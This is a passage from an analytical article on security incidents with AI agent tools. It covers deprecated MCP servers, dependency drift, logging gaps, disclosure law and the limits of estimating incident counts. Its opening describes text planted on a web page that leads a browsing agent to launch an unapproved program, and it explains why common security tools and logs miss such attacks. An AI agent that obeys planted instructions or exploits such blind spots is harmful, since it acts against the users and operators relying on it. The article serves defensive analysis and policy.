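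Glow found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Text planted on a web page could make the agent start a different program instead of the browser. Because the user has approved browsing, the host treats the new program as approved too. The maintainers told Glow that they would not release a fix.

Common security tools are unlikely to raise an alarm, for different reasons:

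- Software that watches a computer for suspicious behaviour sees a trusted program installing a public package, which developers do all day.
- Software that checks a project's components reads the project's list of dependencies, and these servers are not on it.
- An inventory of installed applications does not register them either.
- The flaws have no CVE numbers, so a scanner that looks for known CVEs has nothing to match. CISA could not list them as exploited for the same reason.

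Help Net Security reports that nobody has seen these flaws exploited. This is only weak reassurance, because the usual tools would probably miss an attack, but it isn't evidence of hidden attacks either. An attacker would still need to plant text where an agent using the old server would read it, and get the model to obey it. Investigators have confirmed very few such cases.

Many people still seem to use these servers. The deprecated packages Glow counted have had 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* reports that monthly downloads of an archived database server rose from about 100,000 in November 2025 to 312,000 five months later. One machine can download a package many times, so there are probably fewer machines than downloads. If every machine fetched the package once every two days, the old GitHub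 server's 185,239 downloads in one week would represent about 53,000 machines.

Glow also has a stake in the solution. Its researcher Nadav Claude Cohen says that agent makers could refuse deprecated servers and package owners could fix the flaws, but that security companies can already block the installations.

### Missing records

Even a company that suspects an attack may be unable to reconstruct it, because its software may have changed without its knowledge. Administrators often specify an exact version of an MCP server to prevent this. But *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that a server in his company's lab stayed at the same version for five weeks while running with 15 different sets of supporting packages. The program that launched the server fetched those packages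 again from time to time, and 23 of the 69 changed.

Malicious versions of popular packages may be online for only minutes or hours, as those of LiteLLM were. Someone who checks the server's settings a month later will see the approved version and may wrongly conclude that the machine was safe. To know whether it was, they would need a record of every package present at each launch.

Lagermann reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and his own lab, and the recommended installation methods for 23 of them could cause the same problem. Corelight then froze all the packages for five servers, and nothing changed over two weeks and 457 launches. But frozen packages also miss security fixes, so someone has to review and update them.

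Finding out why an agent acted is harder still. The text that misled it may have been in its context for only a few seconds. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce 12 of their reconstructed incidents at all, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step. Shared credentials add to the difficulty, because a log may record that an account deleted a file without showing which agent was using the account. In VentureBeat's survey, 69% of organisations had agents that shared credentials.

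The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it doesn't explicitly require the logs to cover tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks passed between agents. An attacker who alters an agent's memory gradually might also go unnoticed until the early logs are gone.

### What victims have to report

Most victims of attacks on agent tools have no duty to tell the public. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It applies from August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that amendments have deferred the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, but not ordinary coding assistants. Even in a high-risk system, a flaw like EchoLeak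 would count as a serious incident only if it led to a kind of harm that the Act defines.

Other laws require certain incidents to be reported, whether or not an agent was involved. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Operators of essential services such as energy and transport have further duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers, from September 2026, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Hobbyists who publish free software without selling anything are exempt from that duty, and they write many MCP servers.

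The United States has no single disclosure rule. State laws require companies to notify people whose personal data was exposed. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors.

Suppose a private design studio in any of these places installs a malicious skill that steals the key to its AI provider account. The thief runs up a $4,000 bill before the studio revokes the key. The studio has lost no personal data, has no shareholders to inform and makes no software, so it probably wouldn't have to tell anyone. If it did report the theft to a regulator, the report might never become public.

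Companies may also fear that a report will expose trade secrets or invite blame. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest aviation as a model. EU aviation rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and protect people who report mistakes from punishment.

### Why two lists cannot reveal the hidden number

Biologists have a way to count animals they cannot see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. With *n*₁ fish in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimated total is:

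*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The same method may be unreliable for two lists of incidents. If one list had 100 incidents, another had 80 and they shared 40, the estimate would be 200 incidents in total, with 140 on at least one list and 60 on neither.

The method works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Public lists break this rule because their compilers read the same news sites, security blogs and CVE records. Suppose 1,000 attacks took place but only 150 got any publicity, and two teams each found 100 of the 150. By chance, they would share about 67:

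100 × 100 / 67 ≈ 150

The formula recovers the number of publicised attacks and misses the other 850. An attack that nobody noticed or reported cannot appear on either list, so matching the lists more carefully will not reveal it. Copying between the lists lowers the estimate further, because it increases the overlap without adding information.

The formula can also greatly overestimate the total. This would happen if the two lists covered different kinds of incident, such as malicious packages and break-ins at gateways, and so had almost no entries in common. It would also happen if two teams described the same incident so differently that nobody recognised the match. The Agent Incident Registry and ROGUE-AI have different inclusion rules, so an estimate based on them could suffer from both errors at once. Neither team presents its data as a measure of the total, and Wang and colleagues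 say that theirs probably over-represents incidents that people write about.

A better estimate would need an independently compiled list of attacks, such as one drawn from a random sample of companies that let investigators examine their machines. That list would still miss attacks that left no trace.

### Warnings and doubts

Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University with no product to sell, thought OX's warning was justified and called the flaw "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure". Jake Moore, who is less independent because he advises ESET, which sells antivirus software, went further and told ITPro that "disastrous attacks can and will occur". He argued that supply-chain attacks are already common and that nobody can fully test such new technology. His prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong because it has no date and no definition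 of a disaster.

Pustozerova and colleagues are more cautious about how serious the threat is now. They write that there are many papers on AI security but relatively few documented incidents. Earlier studies found that attackers strongly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain attacks because these are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks on a model. They still recommend preparing for attacks on agents, because an agent that can act on its own could do a lot of damage.

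Their explanation is a good reason to doubt predictions of a wave of clever prompt injections, but not to think that agent tools are safe. The list of easy methods includes stolen tokens and poisoned packages, which attackers used to get their malware into LiteLLM.

### Which evidence each distortion affects

Publicity and silence affect different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Effect of publicity | Effect of silence |
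|---|---|---|
| Published flaws and demonstrations | Large: companies gain from finding more | Small, apart from flaws awaiting a fix |
| Estimates of exposed systems | Large: downloads and extrapolations stand in for vulnerable machines | Local servers are invisible to scans |
| Surveys | Large: suspicions and accidents count as incidents | Respondents can't report attacks they never noticed |
| Attacks on public gateways | Moderate: scans and repeated requests raise totals | Moderate: many firms watch, but victims rarely speak |
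| Malicious packages and skills | Moderate: copies and downloads raise totals | Moderate: scanners miss unusual ones |
| Planted instructions | Large for demonstrations, small for confirmed attacks | Large: the text may vanish and the agent looks like its user |
| Named victims and losses | Some: exposed secrets pass for breaches | Large: few rules require disclosure |

The two distortions therefore don't cancel out. Cutting OX's figure of 200,000 servers to a few thousand would correct an estimate of exposure, but we still wouldn't know how many laptops ran a malicious package last month. Hidden victims are likely, but that doesn't make the 88% figure more accurate. Each figure has to be corrected separately, and nobody yet has the data to do that for attacks that happen on users' own machines.
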